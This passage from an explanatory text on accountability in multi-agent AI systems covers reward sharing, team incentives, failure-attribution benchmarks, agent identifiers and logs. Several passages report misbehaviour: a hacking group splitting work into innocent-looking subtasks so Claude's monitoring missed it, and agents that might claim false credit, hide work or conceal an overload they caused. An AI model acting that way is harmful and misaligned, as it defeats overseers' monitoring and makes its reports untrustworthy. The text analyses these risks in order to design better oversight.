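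Suppose every request earns the group 1 point and every request above 100 costs it 3. Twelve agents then score $120 - 60 = 60$ points, eleven score 80, and ten score 100. Each of the twelve has a difference reward of $60 - 80 = -20$, so each would do better to stop. Once two have stopped, each remaining agent's reward is $+10$, and an agent that started again would get $-20$. (If all twelve react at once, they may all stop and then all start again.)

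The reward depends heavily on the form of the penalty. If the group instead loses 50 points for any breach, however large, twelve agents score 70 and eleven score 60. Each agent's difference reward is then $+10$, so each has a reason to continue, even though ten agents would score 100. The penalty applies whether or not any one agent stops, which is the same problem that the lawyers' test has.

Wolpert and Tumer meant the difference reward to keep each agent's aim the same as the group's. The term $G(z_{-i})$ doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so any choice it makes that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. Agents learn faster with this reward. If we leave the penalty aside and each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to send its 10 requests, an agent's own choice changes the group's score by 10, while the choices of the other eleven typically move it up or down by about 17.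 In a group of a thousand, the others move it by about 158, and an agent that sees only the group's score can hardly tell whether its own choice helped. The difference reward removes this noise, but it can't add a limit that $G$ leaves out.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a group's whole score among its members. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, in a random order. Each agent's share is the amount it adds to the score when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

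$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[G(\text{those before } i,\text{ and } i) - G(\text{those before } i)\Big].$$

With the penalty of 3 per excess request, the first ten agents each add 10 points, and the eleventh and twelfth each subtract 20. Every agent is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so each gets a twelfth of the 60-point total, or 5 points. When one agent sends 20 requests and ten send 10 each, the large agent bears about 18% of a single penalty for the breach, and each small one bears about 8%. Splitting the large agent in two barely changes its share, since each half would bear a twelfth of the penalty and the two together about 17%.

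This is fairer than the lawyers' test, but it gives the agents the wrong incentive. An agent that works gets 5 points and one that stops gets none, so all twelve keep working. The table shows how much an agent gains by sending its 10 requests instead of none, if the other eleven send theirs.

| What the agent receives | Penalty of 3 per excess request | Penalty of 50 for any breach |
|---|---|---|
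| The group's whole score | −20 | +10 |
| Its difference reward | −20 | +10 |
| Its Shapley share | +5 | About +6 |

The operator can avoid both calculations by setting a quota before the run. Suppose each of the twelve agents may send 8 requests a minute, and every request above 8 loses that agent 3 points. Sending 10 earns it $10 - 6 = 4$ points, and sending 8 earns it 8, whatever the others do. If every agent sends 8, the group sends 96 requests a minute. Each agent can see whether it has kept to its quota, and nobody has to estimate what would have happened without that agent. Fixed quotas still waste part of the limit when few agents are busy, but an operator could let agents lend each other unused requests if a record shows who holds them.

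Difference rewards are mainly useful in training. An operator who can calculate them during a run must already know the group's total, and could use that total to stop the group.

### Holmström's theorem on teams

Difference rewards can give each agent the right incentive, but they don't add up to the group's score. With twelve agents and the penalty of 3, they total $-240$ points, while the group scores 60. Shapley shares do add up to the group's score, but they give the wrong incentive. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in his 1982 paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* that teams of people face a general conflict of this kind.

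In Holmström's model, each team member chooses how hard to work and bears the burden of that effort alone. Nobody can observe individual effort, only the joint output, which the members divide entirely among themselves. He proved that under these conditions, no sharing rule makes the efficient amount of effort every member's best choice.

When the shares change smoothly with output, the reason is short. Let $x$ be the output, $a_i$ member $i$'s effort, $c_i(a_i)$ its cost and $s_i(x)$ the member's share. Effort is efficient when a little more of it would cost exactly what it produces:

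$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i).$$

The member compares that cost with the increase in his own share, and stops where

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i).$$

If $s_i(x)$ is a worker's share of the team's output $x$, the effort that is best for him is also best for the team only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, which means that he receives all of any extra output. In a team of twelve, all twelve would have to receive all of it, which is impossible because they are sharing a single output. Suppose an extra hour of work produces 12 and costs the worker 4. With equal shares he gets only 1, so he doesn't work the hour, although the team as a whole would have been 8 better off if he had.

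An outside party can solve this by promising each member a bonus if the output reaches the efficient level, and keeping everything if it doesn't. If the other eleven do their part, a member who slacks off loses his whole bonus instead of a twelfth of what he failed to produce. In Holmström's account, the outsider is there so that the members don't have to share out the whole output among themselves, and it doesn't need to watch anyone work. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that such an outsider profits when the team narrowly misses its target, so it might bribe one member to slack off.

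The theorem has less force for AI agents because a training reward is a number, not money. A developer can give each of the twelve agents the whole output as its reward, which is what a common payoff does. The conflict returns if an operator has to divide something real, such as a computing budget, among agents that each want more of it.

Getting agents to stop also differs from getting people to work hard, because effort raises output while stopping lowers it. An outsider who sees only the output can't tell an agent that stopped because the server was overloaded from one that did nothing. If the outsider rewards the agents for completing 120 jobs, they lose the reward by stopping at 100. The outsider would have to measure the server's load and withhold the reward when the load exceeds the limit.

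Even a penalty on the whole group may not bring it back under the limit. Suppose twelve agents send 10 requests each, and all of them lose their whole reward if the total exceeds 100. If one agent stops, the total is still 110 and that agent still gets nothing. Two have to stop, and neither gains unless the other stops too. In Holmström's team, by contrast, each member's effort is enough to reach the target if the others do their part. The threat works better if only ten agents are running, because if an eleventh joined, it and all the others would lose their reward.

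### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

*Failure attribution* means using the record of a failed run to identify the agent and the step responsible. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. In each run, people had marked the agent and step behind the decisive error, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The team's best method, which used a language model to read the record, named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

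Later methods do better. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, start from the difference between making an error and passing it on. In one of their examples, a program correctly found that the two American presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Their method has three steps:

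1. For each step of the run, a model estimates which earlier steps it relied on.
2. For the one or two likeliest sources, the model judges whether the agent used the information faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one.
3. The model then reads the whole run with these findings and names the decisive step. It may choose a step for which it found no fault.

| Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
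|---|---|---|
| Natural failures of a hand-built team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Natural failures of automatically designed teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Planted errors in a team with an orchestrator | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Planted errors in a team that debates | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Planted errors in a team that works in sequence | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The natural failures are the 184 runs from Who&When. The method named the right agent in about 64% of them and the right step in about 47%. The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the error that caused each failure is known.

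Small models can also identify the responsible agent well if developers train them to do it. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters for this task. On one benchmark, it named the responsible agent 14 percentage points more often than the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

#### When there is no single culprit

Some high scores depend on how people labelled the runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied single agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of these runs, a rule that always named the last step as the decisive one matched the labels 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, without reading the runs. Most of the agents had failed by giving up, and the labelling convention counts the point where an agent gives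 up as the decisive step. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 66 had a step after which success was no longer possible.

Experts also disagree about which steps are faulty. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists marked every faulty step in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code. The paper recommends ranking the steps by how many experts object to them, instead of looking for one correct answer.

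The usual definition fits the twelve agents even less well. Correcting any one agent's requests still leaves at least 110 requests, so the run has no decisive error. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a method finds a mistake that somebody made, and we can learn little from them about breaches in which every action was acceptable. In some failures, the fault lies in how people set up the group. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

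The task can also be at fault, as in the July incident, where many of the agents had a test question with no solution. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether the agent or the task caused a failure in software engineering. When the judge could run code and tests, it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.833 against 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker judges too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task, so a developer who relied on one might not fix a fault in the agent.

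### Judging the system instead of its members

Most safety methods make a single model follow human wishes. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not assume a group of such models will do the same. The researchers note that agents can interpret the same instruction differently, as when one vehicle brakes hard at a warning to slow down and another hardly brakes. Agents can also accept and repeat each other's false statements until the whole group treats them as facts. The order in which they speak can change the group's plan, even if every agent starts with the same information.

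Hu and colleagues propose "global agreement", in which agents understand each other and stay in line with human values as a group. They say developers should measure this for the whole system throughout its life. AI moderators would oversee routine work, and people would decide ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. They also reviewed ten kinds of application, from software development to financial trading, and found that none had safeguards against hostile agents or outsiders.

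The twelve agents support the main argument, because examining them one at a time would not reveal the breach. But agreement among agents is a doubtful remedy, since the twenty server agents already agree about everything and the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly agreed on what to do. The part of the proposal that would help them is measuring the whole system against what people want, which for the server could be as simple as a load meter. The paper is an argument and a review of other work, and it contains no test of whether its approach prevents failures.

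### Identifiers and logs

People can't hold anyone responsible for an agent if they don't know whose it is. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents *identifiers*, somewhat like car registration plates. An identifier would distinguish one running copy from another and could point to information such as the model it runs on, the company that operates it and any earlier incidents. Chan and colleagues also proposed monitoring agents as they run and keeping activity logs of what each agent did and which tools it used.

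A name that anyone can type is not enough to identify a sender. Cryptographic signatures help only if recipients check them, which at least one agent in the July attack failed to do. Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they contain whatever users told their agents.

Each agent's log can look harmless even when the group's activity is harmful. Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to split the work into subtasks that looked innocent and gave them to separate subagents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to connect the subtasks. Monitors that examine one agent's log at a time are badly suited to such cases, so each agent's identifier should also show which person or agent started it and for what job. An operator could then examine together everything that came from one request.

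For the twelve agents, a useful log entry would record the time, the agent, the number of requests, the group's total at that moment and the person who started the run. The first three show who did what. The total shows whether anyone could have known about the breach, which is needed to judge Thompson's excuse of ignorance. The person's name tells the service's owner whom to contact.

### What blame does to behaviour

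Rewarding agents individually can damage the records used to assign the rewards, because it encourages agents to claim false credit and hide their work. Anderson gives the example of automated research in which every agent can see the others' changes to the shared code. Rewarding whichever agent made the best contribution might teach agents to disguise their work, which would also make it harder for people to read.

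Blame can also discourage reporting. Suppose an agent notices that it helped overload the service. It loses 5 points for its part if it reports the overload, and 20 if it keeps quiet and is found out. The agent then does better by keeping quiet if the chance of discovery is below 25%. The operator can change this by waiving the penalty for agents that report promptly.

American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An operator would need similar exceptions, because otherwise an agent could break any rule and escape the penalty by reporting itself.

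Penalties after the event have another weakness with agents that exist only for one task. A worker may behave better because he could lose his job, but no later penalty can affect a copy of a language model that ends with its task. A developer can change the model so that later copies behave differently, but this takes effect only after the harm and doesn't deter the copy that caused it. A bad reputation attached to an identifier would deter the operator, provided that the operator can't switch to a new identifier.

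The operator and its staff will still be around to face a penalty, so the prospect of one can influence what they do beforehand. The company could name one person to watch the group's total, with the authority to stop every agent and a duty to explain whether or not they use it. That should counter diffusion of responsibility, as putting one coder in charge of safety seemed to do in the sepsis experiment. But blaming someone who had no way to see the total and stop the agents would be unfair and wouldn't help the service.

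In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that making people answerable improves their judgement only under particular conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. They shouldn't know the audience's views in advance, and the audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons. It should also ask how they reached the decision instead of judging them by the result.

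People who know the views of those they must answer to tend to adopt those views. If they learn only after committing to a decision that they will have to justify it, they tend to defend it. People who have to answer for results may put still more into a failing course of action, so this kind of accountability could make someone less willing to stop a group of agents when it should stop.

An engineer in charge of the twelve agents should therefore learn before the run that an independent reviewer will ask what she checked and why she let them continue. If she instead expects her manager to ask at the end of the day why the agents completed so few jobs, she has a reason to leave them running. These findings come from people, and nobody appears to have tested whether the same conditions matter for a language model doing her job.
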